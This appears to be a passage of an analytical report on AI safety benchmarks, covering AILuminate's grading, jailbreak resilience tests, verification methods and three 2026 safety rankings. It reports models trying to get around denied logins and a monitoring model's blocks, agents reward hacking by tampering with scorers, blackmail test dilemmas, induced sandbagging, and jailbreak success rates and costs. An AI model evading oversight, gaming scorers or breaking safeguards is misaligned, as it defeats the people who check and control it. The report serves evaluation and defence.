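| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models as judges |
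| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of fixed phrases |

Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for over-refusal. A developer that computes its safety average from several refusal tests and only one over-refusal test can therefore raise the average by making its model refuse more requests, harmful or harmless.

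The evidence for more than one factor is strong, but the number three and the factors' names are less certain. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that some statistical criteria favour two factors. The factors also coincide with the types of scorer, as the last column of the table shows, and the five of the eight benchmarks that supposedly test the refusal of harmful requests are spread over all three factors. Some apparent differences between kinds of safety may therefore be differences between scoring methods, as in the experiment that crossed five benchmarks' prompts and scorers. Scoring the same answers with a single method would help to settle this.

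Item response theory can also reveal suspicious patterns of answers. A model of any ability is unlikely to pass hard items but fail easy ones, even if its total score looks normal. To test this check, the researchers told models to be as cautious as possible on either all or only some of the items in a HarmBench evaluation. They call this sandbagging, which usually means deliberate underperformance, though here it made the models look safer. The check flagged more than 90% of runs where the model was cautious on only some items, but only 35% of runs where it was cautious throughout. Comparing the results with the model's earlier ones caught most of the runs the check missed.

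These detection rates apply only to models that follow a crude instruction. The researchers did not test models trained to hide such behaviour, which they expect to be harder to catch. The check also flags 10% of honest models. If five models in every 100 were selectively cautious, it would catch most of the five but also flag nine or ten of the others, so a flag justifies investigating a model but does not prove that it is selectively cautious.

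A related check could expose a case like Llama 4. The researchers stored models' answers to 500 items, then collected new answers later and matched them to the stored ones. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. If a developer publishes its model's test answers, an outsider could use this method to check whether the released model behaves like the one that was tested.

### When a higher score counts as progress

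Developers can reply that finding failures and training on them is how models improve. This is right for a narrow fault. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly against a specific jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. If the jailbreak no longer works after training, the developer has fixed the intended fault, and the higher score is fair evidence of that.

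The blackmail dilemmas are different because hardly anyone needs to know whether a model will blackmail the fictional employee in the test. The dilemmas are useful as a sample of what a model might do when its goals conflict with its instructions. They stop being a fair sample once the model has trained on close copies of them, just as a safety filter's training prompts are not a fair test of the filter. The developer then needs other evidence to support claims about how the model handles such conflicts in general.

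That evidence has to come from tests that were not used as training material or to choose between datasets. The advice data meets this standard better than the look-alike dilemmas, since it also improved the audit results. OpenAI offers similar evidence for Astra from two tests it built after training ended. In one, the model meets a barrier, such as a denied login, while doing office work. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In the other, a second model has just blocked one of the tested model's commands. Sol tried to get past the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none.

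A model can't have been trained on a test newer than itself, but it may have been trained on similar situations. OpenAI says that it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks during training, so Astra's training probably included barriers of some kind. Outsiders can't see how different those tasks were, so they can't tell whether the 19% is progress on respecting limits in general.

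The gain should also remain when the model shows no sign of recognising the test. It should not come from the model refusing more requests of every kind, as it partly did for the Olmo model that Neuwinger and colleagues trained.

Independent tests also become less reliable with repeated use. Each time a developer uses an audit to choose between training methods, the developer favours models that do well on that particular audit, even if no audit case enters the training data. As with prompts tuned on test items, the remedy is to hold back some tests until the end.

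Disclosure takes much less work, because a developer already knows which tests resemble its training data, when it built each one and whether it used the results to make training decisions. OpenAI added some of this information to the Astra report six days after publication. Outsiders can't verify such statements, but they can write their own new tests. The UK AI Security Institute did this for Astra after models had attacked real open-source projects.

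## AILuminate: a public grade based on secret test questions

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that began with speed tests for machine learning, keeps the prompts secret in AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chat systems, so that developers can't train on them. It sends the prompts to a system, has secret judge models mark the answers, and converts the violation rate into a public grade from "Poor" to "Excellent". In *AILUMINATE*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) want the grade to help people without technical training decide whether to buy, release or permit a system, but those people have to trust most of the test without being able to check it.

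### From prompt to verdict

AILuminate covers 12 hazard categories. Five concern physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Five concern other harm: non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property. The remaining two are sexual content and specialised advice (medical, legal, financial or electoral). A company may leave these two out because they are a problem only in some products.

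Three outside suppliers wrote most of the prompts in two styles. A "naive" user asks directly for something harmful, while a "knowledgeable" user adds a simple excuse, such as being an AI safety researcher. MLCommons drew two random sets of 12,000 prompts from the same pool, with 1,000 prompts per category in each set. One is a practice set that developers can use to find problems, and the other is the official set used for the grade. A tenth of the practice set is public, and MLCommons supplies the rest on request. MLCommons now calls all 12,000 practice prompts "public", which may mean only that anyone can request them.

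The invented question about the neighbour's back door would fall under non-violent crimes. MLCommons would send it with no follow-up messages. Several judge models would then classify the answer as meeting or breaking a published standard, and a secret rule would combine their results. The standard permits common knowledge but forbids combining available facts into a plan for a crime. A remark that some latches are weak might therefore pass, but step-by-step instructions would not.

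The standard's rule on specialised advice is hard to defend. Advice passes if it includes a disclaimer, and annotators must not consider whether it is correct. An answer that recommends a dangerous dose would therefore pass in that category if it added "consult a doctor", and sound advice would fail without a disclaimer. Outsiders can at least see this problem, because MLCommons publishes the standard even though it hides the official prompts.

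### Why the prompts and judges are secret

MLCommons hides the official prompts to limit contamination, and holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set.

MLCommons keeps the judges secret for a different reason. A developer with a copy of them could build them into its product as a filter that replaces any answer they flag with a refusal. The system would then get a perfect score but still give users every harmful answer that the judges miss. It therefore withholds the names of the judge models, their training data and the rule that combines their verdicts.

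The drawback is that outsiders can't measure the judges' errors. Ghosh and colleagues write that MLCommons tuned the judges to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, which gives them a high rate of false alarms. But according to the paper's appendix, a questionnaire about ways the benchmark could fail, the judges reliably achieve a low rate of false alarms. Anyone with access to the judges and a few hundred labelled answers could find out which claim is right.

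The official prompts also become less secret with use. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reports that no tested model had advance access to the prompts or the judges. But many systems run only on their developers' servers, so MLCommons has to send the prompts there. A developer that keeps logs could find the prompts and train its next model on them. Ghosh and colleagues list this risk in their questionnaire. For version 1.0, MLCommons did not search the internet for leaked prompts or add marker strings to the files. It planned to introduce new prompts periodically and compare results on the new and old prompts.

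MLCommons is in a much better position than Young was to detect training on known prompts, because its two sets are random draws from the same pool. Suppose a system's true violation rate is 2% on both sets. The standard error of the difference between its two scores is

SE = √( 0.02 × 0.98 × (1/12,000 + 1/12,000) ) ≈ 0.0018

so the scores should differ by less than 0.35 percentage points 95% of the time. The margin would be wider if many prompts are variants of one another. Even so, a system that scores 1% on the practice set and 2% on the official set has very probably trained on the practice prompts or close copies of them. MLCommons could publish both scores for the cost of one extra run.

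MLCommons also has rules against gaming, and violations can lead to a permanent ban. If a developer advertises a grade, the product must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the tested system. This rule would exclude an entry like the special version of Llama 4, though MLCommons relies partly on developers' own declarations to enforce it.

### How a violation rate becomes a grade

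The score is the percentage of answers that the judges mark as unsafe:

*S* = (unsafe answers / all answers) × 100%

For most grades, MLCommons divides this by the score of a reference system:

*S*\* = *S* / *S*(reference)

To choose the reference, MLCommons considers systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. It finds the two with the lowest violation rates and uses the higher of the two rates. The reference is therefore a level of safety that widely available technology already reaches, and at least two such systems always earn "Good" or better. Using the second-best score also prevents one exceptionally safe small model from lowering other systems' grades.

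| Grade | Rule | Violation rate if the reference scores 2% | Violation rate if the reference scores 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | *S* ≤ 0.1% | up to 0.1% | up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | *S*\* ≤ 0.5 | up to 1% | up to 0.3% |
| Good | 0.5 < *S*\* < 1.5 | between 1% and 3% | between 0.3% and 0.9% |
| Fair | 1.5 ≤ *S*\* < 3 | from 3% to just under 6% | from 0.9% to just under 1.8% |
| Poor | *S*\* ≥ 3 | 6% or more | 1.8% or more |

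Suppose a system gives 108 unsafe answers to the 12,000 official prompts, a violation rate of 0.9%. If the reference scores 2%, *S*\* is 0.45 and the system is "Very Good". If small open models then improve until the reference scores 0.6%, *S*\* becomes 1.5 and the system drops to "Fair" with the same answers. Because 1.5 is exactly the boundary, one fewer unsafe answer would make it "Good".

If every system eventually passed a fixed mark, the mark would no longer help buyers choose or give developers a reason to improve. Relative grades avoid this problem, but buyers can't learn from them how often a system gives harmful answers. Buyers also can't compare a "Good" from one year with a "Good" from another unless MLCommons publishes the reference scores.

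Because the grades are relative, a system can also earn a "Good" with a very high violation rate. In an unfinished Chinese version, MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, the "Good" band for indiscriminate weapons extends to a violation rate of 89.5%. No system could be graded "Poor" in that category, because the threshold, three times the reference score, is above 100%. MLCommons labels this version a work in progress, and many of the flagged answers may be judge errors, but the grading rule allows such a result.

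"Excellent" is the only grade with a fixed limit, 12 unsafe answers out of 12,000. MLCommons set the limit well beyond what systems could achieve at the time, to encourage progress. But the judges' errors may make the grade unattainable. If they wrongly flag one safe answer in 200, a system that never gives an unsafe answer will be rated 0.5% unsafe, above the 0.1% limit. A perfectly safe system can expect to earn "Excellent" only if the judges wrongly flag no more than about one safe answer in 1,000, which is difficult to achieve with judges tuned to flag too much.

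Ghosh and colleagues argue that false alarms matter much less for the relative grades because the reference system's score contains them too. But false alarms add a similar amount to both scores, which pulls the ratio towards 1 and makes systems look more alike than they are. Suppose a system's true violation rate is 0.5% and the reference's is 2%, so that *S*\* should be 0.25. If the judges catch every unsafe answer but also flag 2% of safe ones, the measured scores are about 2.5% and 4.0%. *S*\* is then 0.63, and the system drops from "Very Good" to "Good".

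### Error bands, single prompts and missing systems

Ghosh and colleagues consider judge error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and acknowledge that a system's error band can span several grades. Random variation in which prompts are selected can be enough to cause this. For the system that scored 0.9%, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 1.1%. If the reference scores 2%, that interval includes both "Very Good" and "Good".

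The benchmark also tests only single prompts, so it misses a user who gradually talks a system into helping across 20 messages. Neither of its two kinds of user is an expert attacker, who would get many more unsafe answers, according to Ghosh and colleagues. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the testing company PRISM Eval repeatedly adapted attack prompts to the system under test, and the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

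MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives English grades for 15 systems, all from the 2024 generation. Four are "Very Good", including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and eight are "Good", including GPT-4o. Two are "Fair", and one, the openly documented research model OLMo, is "Poor". None is "Excellent". Mistral Large is "Fair" without an output filter and "Good" with one, so a buyer needs to know which configuration a grade belongs to.

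The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades only three systems. It also lists three eligible systems without grades, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, because their providers had prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit the results. A provider that expects a bad grade can therefore avoid one, although readers can see which eligible systems are ungraded. The page warns that the tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal weaknesses but a good result doesn't establish that a system is safe.

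### The resilience gap

In October 2025, MLCommons released a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, version 0.5, to cover some of the attacks that the main test leaves out. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, tested 39 text systems with open weights and did not name them. They first sent each system 1,200 ordinary prompts from the public part of the practice set. Then they rewrote every prompt with each of a set of attack tactics, such as role-play or translation into another language, and sent the results to the same systems. The main measure is

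resilience gap = share of safe answers to ordinary prompts − share of safe answers under attack

Under attack, the average share of safe answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, a gap of 19.8 percentage points. All 39 systems did worse, and 35 received a lower grade. Five systems that also accept images had an average gap of 25.3 points, though one of them did better under attack.

Even on ordinary prompts, a system could give unsafe answers 23% of the time and still be graded "Good". MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives the grade boundaries as 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3% unsafe answers, which implies that the reference's rate was about 15.4%.

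The size of the gap is uncertain because the new judge, a single model, makes many mistakes. On 921 labelled items that Goel and colleagues had altered with the attack tactics, it missed 17.1% of unsafe answers and flagged 29.7% of safe ones. In *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, MLCommons promises a strict like-for-like comparison because the same judge marks the answers before and after the attacks. This works only if the judge makes the same errors in both conditions, but it evidently flags a smaller share of safe answers when the prompts are ordinary. If it flagged 29.7% of them there too, every system's reported violation rate on ordinary prompts would be at least 29.7%, and the average was only 20.1%.

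Part of the gap may therefore come from the judge. Under attack, the average reported violation rate was 39.9%. With the judge's published error rates, the correction formula from Lee and colleagues gives a true rate of

(0.399 + 0.703 − 1) / (0.703 + 0.829 − 1) ≈ 19%

which is slightly lower than the uncorrected 20.1% for ordinary prompts. If the judge were perfect on ordinary prompts, the average gap would disappear. If everything it flagged there were a false alarm, the gap would be about 19 points. Some attacks clearly work, since all but one of the tactics reduced at least one system's share of safe answers by more than 30 points, but the average gap can't be trusted until MLCommons publishes separate error rates for the two conditions. MLCommons itself considers the judge's error rates unsuitable for high-stakes decisions.

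The gap also depends on which tactics are included. Two tactics had a large effect and at least one had almost none, but all count equally, so adding weak tactics makes every system look more resilient. The specific attacks are secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't judge whether the selection is reasonable.

The jailbreak test covered only anonymous open-weight systems, so it provides no direct evidence about closed systems such as Claude or GPT-4o. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) mentions the "Very Good" and "Good" grades of several leading models and then the drop under attack "across all models tested", so a reader could easily conclude that the leading models were the ones that dropped.

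### Developments in 2026

In February 2026, MLCommons published a taxonomy of single-prompt attacks as a basis for future tests. It assigns each attack to exactly one category, based on how the attack manipulates a model. Testers can use it to check that no important type of attack is missing and that no type dominates the average. MLCommons also recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each family of attacks, because a judge with a low overall error rate can still make many errors on one family.

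The taxonomy is not a new release of the benchmark. MLCommons had planned to release version 1.0 of the jailbreak test in the first quarter of 2026, with a more accurate judge and results that name the systems tested, but in June its website still listed the version 0.5 draft. The safety benchmark was still at version 1.0, although insideHPC had called the February 2025 French release version 1.1. Tests for AI agents are in development.

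According to MLCommons, two international standards on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised methods. AILuminate is not itself an ISO standard, and these citations don't certify that its grades are accurate. MLCommons is also helping to write ISO/IEC 42119-8, on what makes a good benchmark. It says that ISO sets broad requirements and benchmarks translate them into measurements.

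### How outsiders could check a secret score

Buyers have some reason to want more than MLCommons' word. Staff from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in its working group, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Companies that sponsored AILuminate could also have their systems included in the first results. Nothing suggests that MLCommons favoured any company, but outsiders currently have no way to confirm that it didn't. Several techniques could give buyers evidence for part of what they now have to take on trust.

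The easiest option is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test in advance. A standard function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 64-character string. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same string. MLCommons could publish the fingerprint of the official prompts, the judges and the combining rule before it tests any system. If it later released the files, anyone could recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the files had not changed since that date.

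A slightly more elaborate version would let people check one prompt at a time. MLCommons would add a random string to each prompt, so that nobody could confirm a guess at its wording, and calculate a fingerprint of the two together. It would then combine the fingerprints in pairs, combine the results in pairs, and so on until one remained, which it would publish. To prove later that a particular prompt was among the 12,000, it would release that prompt, its random string and 14 intermediate fingerprints, without revealing any other prompt.

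A fingerprint can't show that MLCommons actually used those prompts in a test, or that no developer had seen them. A dishonest tester could also fingerprint ten sets of prompts and later reveal the one with the most convenient results, so testers should register a single set for each version. Goel and colleagues already recommend a registry of fingerprints for the prompts, answers and settings of each jailbreak test, but they intend the registry for auditors.

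Fingerprints become more useful when the tester releases retired items. Outsiders could then look for ambiguous prompts, read the answers and see where the judges went wrong. AILuminate's reserve prompts make this feasible, and MLCommons owns all the prompts and has the right to publish them. But replacements cost money, released prompts help developers train for similar ones, and the check may come after buyers have moved on to newer models.

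A random sample can reduce the delay and the number of prompts lost. Suppose outsiders choose 300 of the 12,000 prompts at random after MLCommons has published the fingerprint, and find no faults in them. If 1% of all the prompts were faulty, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Outsiders could be fairly confident that less than 1% of the set is faulty. MLCommons would have to replace only the 300 prompts they saw, which is 2.5% of the set.

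MLCommons could also let a second body rerun the test. If the two scores agreed, that would be good evidence that the first wasn't invented or caused by a software error. But a rerun with the same prompts and judges would repeat any faults in them, so the second body should also have people mark a sample of the answers. The AI Verify Foundation in Singapore has relevant experience, but it helped to develop AILuminate and wouldn't be fully independent. Giving another body access to the prompts would also increase the risk of a leak.

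Trusted hardware could reduce that risk. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, known as a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. Schnabl and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose using such an environment for safety benchmarks and built a prototype that tests Llama 3.1. For AILuminate, the procedure could work like this:

1. MLCommons and the developer inspect the test program and agree on its fingerprint.
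2. The developer sends its encrypted model into the sealed area, and MLCommons sends its encrypted prompts and judges.
3. The program runs the test and releases only the score.
4. The processor signs a statement that links the score to the fingerprints of the program, the model, the prompts and the judges.
5. Outsiders check the signature with a key from the processor's manufacturer.

The developer never sees the prompts, which would otherwise go to its servers, and MLCommons never sees the model's weights. Schnabl and colleagues also want users to be able to verify that they are talking to the model that passed. Outsiders would still have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from supposedly sealed areas. The developer would also have to load its whole product, including filters and system prompt, since a signed score for the bare model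 wouldn't apply to the product.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it, and it relies on mathematics rather than trust in the processor. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) uses such proofs to show that a model with private weights achieved a stated score on public test data. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, runs the model and generates a short proof that those weights produced the answers and the score. Anyone can check the proof quickly. Because the proof refers to a particular fingerprint, the developer can't earn the score with one model and attribute it to another.

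This is a poor fit for AILuminate because its prompts must also stay secret. A proof can hide the prompts from the public, but whoever generates it normally needs both the weights and the prompts, so either the developer would see the prompts or MLCommons would see the weights. Generating a proof also takes far more computation than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for large language models. A complete proof would have to cover the judges as well.

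The signed statement and the mathematical proof would be just as valid for a bad test. If the judges flagged nearly every answer, as the ForbiddenQuestions scorer does, either method would certify the resulting violation rate. Either would also certify a pass for the dangerous dose with a disclaimer. To find such faults, people have to read the standard and a sample of the prompts and answers. MLCommons could make this possible by releasing a few hundred retired items, which would require no special hardware.

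## Three public safety rankings of 2026 and what their numbers mean

Buyers can't tell from AILuminate's grades how often a system gives harmful answers. Three safety rankings that appeared in the second half of 2026 do give numbers, but each uses a different unit. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against misuse. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way past those safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* reports that there is no agreed way to compare such safeguards across models, at least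 for biological misuse.

| | Safety Index | Frontier Hazard Tracker | AI Security Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models | Gray Swan, an AI security company | FAR.AI, a research non-profit |
| Launch | 1 December | 1 December | 29 July |
| Unit | Weighted average of two percentages | Chance of a break within one attempt (misuse tests) | Dollars per reliable attack |
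| Test material | Five tests, four of them public | 17 benchmarks with private items | 360 harmful requests and 1,500 candidate attacks |
| Models | 56 | 54 in the chemical and biological tests | Four flagship models, all closed |

### Averaging refusals and helpful answers

The Safety Index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and privacy for now because the right answer on those topics depends on judgement or context. A model's score combines the share of harmful requests it refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the first.

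Two models can earn the same average in very different ways. Suppose refusals make up two-thirds of the score.

| Invented model | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Score | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 60% | 86 | 79.5 |
| B | 84% | 90% | 86 | 87 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67 | 50 |

Model B answers 16 times as many harmful requests as model A, while model A refuses four times as many legitimate questions. A company that makes a homework helper for children would probably choose A, and a chemistry department might choose B. The tie also depends on the weights, since B is 7.5 points ahead if both halves count equally. No choice of weights is neutral, because the weights determine how many refused legitimate questions count as much as one answered harmful request.

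One of the five tests comes from FORTRESS. Scale Labs runs a ranking on FORTRESS that reports the two halves separately, ordering models by risk score with the over-refusal score next to it in brackets. Artificial Analysis also charts refusal rates separately, so readers of the index can find out how a model scored 86. An average over a few tests may still not rank models reliably.

### Filters on closed models only

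Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' servers, where safety filters may block requests, but runs open models itself without those filters. It does this to simulate what a motivated attacker could do, since an attacker has to go through the maker to use a closed model but can download an open model and run it unfiltered.

The index therefore compares a closed model plus its filters with an open model alone. Suppose each model would refuse 80% of harmful requests unaided, and the closed model's filter blocks three-quarters of the rest. The closed model then scores 95% for refusals and the open one 80%, although the two models are equally cautious. The filter may also block harmless requests, which would reduce the closed model's lead.

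This comparison suits a government that worries about misuse, but it would mislead a company that plans to run an open model behind a filter, because the filter would make the company's product safer than the score suggests. Such a company can use Artificial Analysis's separate chart to compare open models with one another.

The test arguably makes open models look safer than they would be against a motivated attacker. An attacker can also remove a downloaded model's tendency to refuse, after which the original model's refusal rate hardly matters. Somebody had done this to the three "abliterated" models in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment.

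Of the other two rankings, FAR.AI's covers only closed models. All of them had whatever protection their makers provide, and the results don't show how open models would do. Gray Swan ranks both kinds, and Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open models did worst when they worked as agents.

### One attempt and a hundred attempts

In November, Gray Swan measured a 1.4% chance that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons would succeed against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The figure was 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker can try more than once, however. If every attempt has the same chance *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

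*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Model | 1 attempt (measured) | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 69% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 95% | 99.7% |

On a single attempt, Neon is about four times as likely to fail as Astra. According to the formula, it is only 1.3 times as likely to have failed after 100 attempts. The per-attempt figure is therefore most informative about attackers who give up or get banned after a few tries.

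Real attempts are probably not independent. Suppose a model always answers 14 requests out of 1,000 and never answers the others. Its measured rate is also 1.4%, but repeating one of the refused requests 100 times will never get an answer. Such differences between requests make the formula's results too high. An attacker who learns from each refusal raises the true figure, as PRISM Eval's study for MLCommons showed.

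A public contest that Gray Swan ran in November gives some idea of how unevenly people succeed at breaking models. In 12 days, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke them 157,308 times, a success rate of 2.8% per message. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, a person would have a better than even chance of at least one break after 25 messages. The average participant sent more than 1,200, yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, broke any model.

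This is suggestive but not conclusive, because many of the others may have given up after a few messages. The models' break rates also differed greatly, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The contest's way of counting is a better reason to doubt that attempts are independent. It counts each message as an attempt, but messages in one conversation build on one another, so ten messages may be ten steps of a single attack.

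The tracker's reward-hacking test measures how often an agent cheats on an ordinary task with no attacker involved. An agent might cheat, for example, by tampering with the program that scores its work. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

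The gap between Astra and Flash is far too big to be due to chance, but chance could explain the order at the top, where Astra's 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% are practically the same result. The score is an average over only 25 scenarios, so Astra could get 0.8% by cheating in a fifth of the runs of only one scenario.

### The price of a reliable attack

FAR.AI counts an attack as a "universal jailbreak" only if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain has 72 requests, and outside experts reviewed half of them. Timm and colleagues generated 1,000 candidate attacks at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

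| Model | Found among 1,000 random candidates | Found among 500 expert candidates | Headline cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

These are results for models from July, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer ones.

A cost is easier to grasp than a violation rate, but it depends heavily on the method. FAR.AI's launch article, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. The technical report defines this kind of average as the money spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, though, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first. Roughly,

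cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

The imagined attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. The attacker then tests the remaining candidates on 103 requests and stops at the first candidate that passes. The correction matters when the successful candidates resemble one another. If ten of them are variations on one idea, an attacker who hasn't found that idea has missed all ten.

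By this method, Grok's cyber figure is $206, more than eight times the headline figure. It rises to $954 for an attacker who skips the short test. All three figures describe the same model and the same attacks. These choices hardly affect the order of the models, since Grok stays cheapest and Gemini second in all of FAR.AI's checks, so the ranking is much more trustworthy than the dollar figures. The dollar figures also assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that they are not market prices.

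Because the formula includes the price per query, a developer that doubled its prices would double the cost of attacking its model without improving any safeguard.

The $14,000 for Claude and GPT is a different kind of figure, because it depends on how much FAR.AI tested. When none of 1,000 random candidates works, the true share of working ones could still be as high as about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. FAR.AI converts that upper limit into a minimum cost. Testing twice as many candidates without a success would have roughly doubled the minimum, even with no change to the model. FAR.AI drew the candidates from a pool of more than 100 million combinations, so the test can't rule out some 300,000 working attacks, though nobody has found one.

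The automatic judge's errors also affect the counts. On 600 answers labelled by people, the judge missed 23.6% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the rest. Timm and colleagues had people recheck only the answers where the judge and the first label disagreed, so rechecking could only raise the agreement, which went from 86% to 89%.

Missing a quarter of harmful answers is a serious problem when the bar is 75%. If the judge missed that share for every attack, one that always worked would score about 76% and barely count. In biology the judge missed a third, so the same attack would score about 67% and not count. The miss rate is probably lower for the most effective attacks, since FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. Still, the judge's misses may partly explain why Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have none in that domain. For Claude and GPT, the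 labelled sample contained no confirmed harmful answers, so the judge's miss rate for those models is unknown.

FAR.AI's dollar figures can't be checked against Gray Swan's percentages. At a 2.3% chance per attempt, an attacker needs about 43 attempts on average to get one harmful answer from GPT-6.2 Sol. If each attempt cost five cents, that would be about $2. FAR.AI's minimum for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol is thousands of times higher. Both figures can be right, because one harmful answer is much easier to get than an attack that works on three-quarters of all requests in a domain. Someone missing a single fact needs only one harmful answer, while someone who wants help with a long project is closer to needing the broader attack.

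### Who can rerun the tests, and who pays

Four of the Safety Index's five tests are public, so outsiders can rerun most of it. They would need the exact settings to get the same scores, and names such as "FORTRESS-AA" suggest that Artificial Analysis adapted the public versions. The fifth test, which checks whether refusals hold up under common attacks, is the firm's own.

Public items are also open to contamination and gaming. The firm guards against this more carefully in its ranking of general ability, where private test sets or held-out answers now account for 60% of the weight (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Developers have just as much reason to train on safety prompts, so the Safety Index seems more exposed.

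Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which means outsiders can't rerun its tests. They can redraw its charts, because it publishes the data behind them under an open licence. It also keeps a log of changes and invites people to report errors.

FAR.AI removed the details of successful attacks from its public report because they would help attackers. Timm and colleagues offer the full version on request to government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers of advanced models and established security researchers. This is a sensible compromise because the people best able to find mistakes can check the full version, though everyone else has to rely on them to report any they find.

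Each publisher has ties to the companies it ranks. Gray Swan sells testing and protection to AI developers and to businesses that use AI, as its *Research-First AI Security* explains. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, the company offers developers findings they can cite in their model reports. Its co-founder Zico Kolter is on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*, and an OpenAI model leads the reward-hacking ranking. There is no sign that these ties influenced the results, and Gray Swan has an independence policy, but outsiders cannot check for influence when test items are private.

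FAR.AI is a non-profit, but it also tests models for developers before release. Its head, Adam Gleave, mentions this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an article he wrote with Barton-Cooper arguing that developers treat outside researchers poorly when they report jailbreaks. Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a list of risks that it developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft, both of which make AI models. Gray Swan is among the supporting partners, so the two December rankings are not entirely separate.

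### From a failure rate to harm in use

The headline numbers of all three rankings come from yes-or-no verdicts on whether a model refused or an attack worked. In a review first published in January 2026, Yu and colleagues found that 166 of 210 safety benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on such pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those justify their grades with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 use their authors' own judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative.

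A pass/fail rate also ignores how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × real-world prevalence

The first factor is the share of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. The second is the share of all real requests that are of this kind. The example uses Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and estimates prevalence from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The figures in the table are easier to read when expressed per million requests.

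| Category | Refusal rate | Such requests per million | Not refused per million, as printed | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
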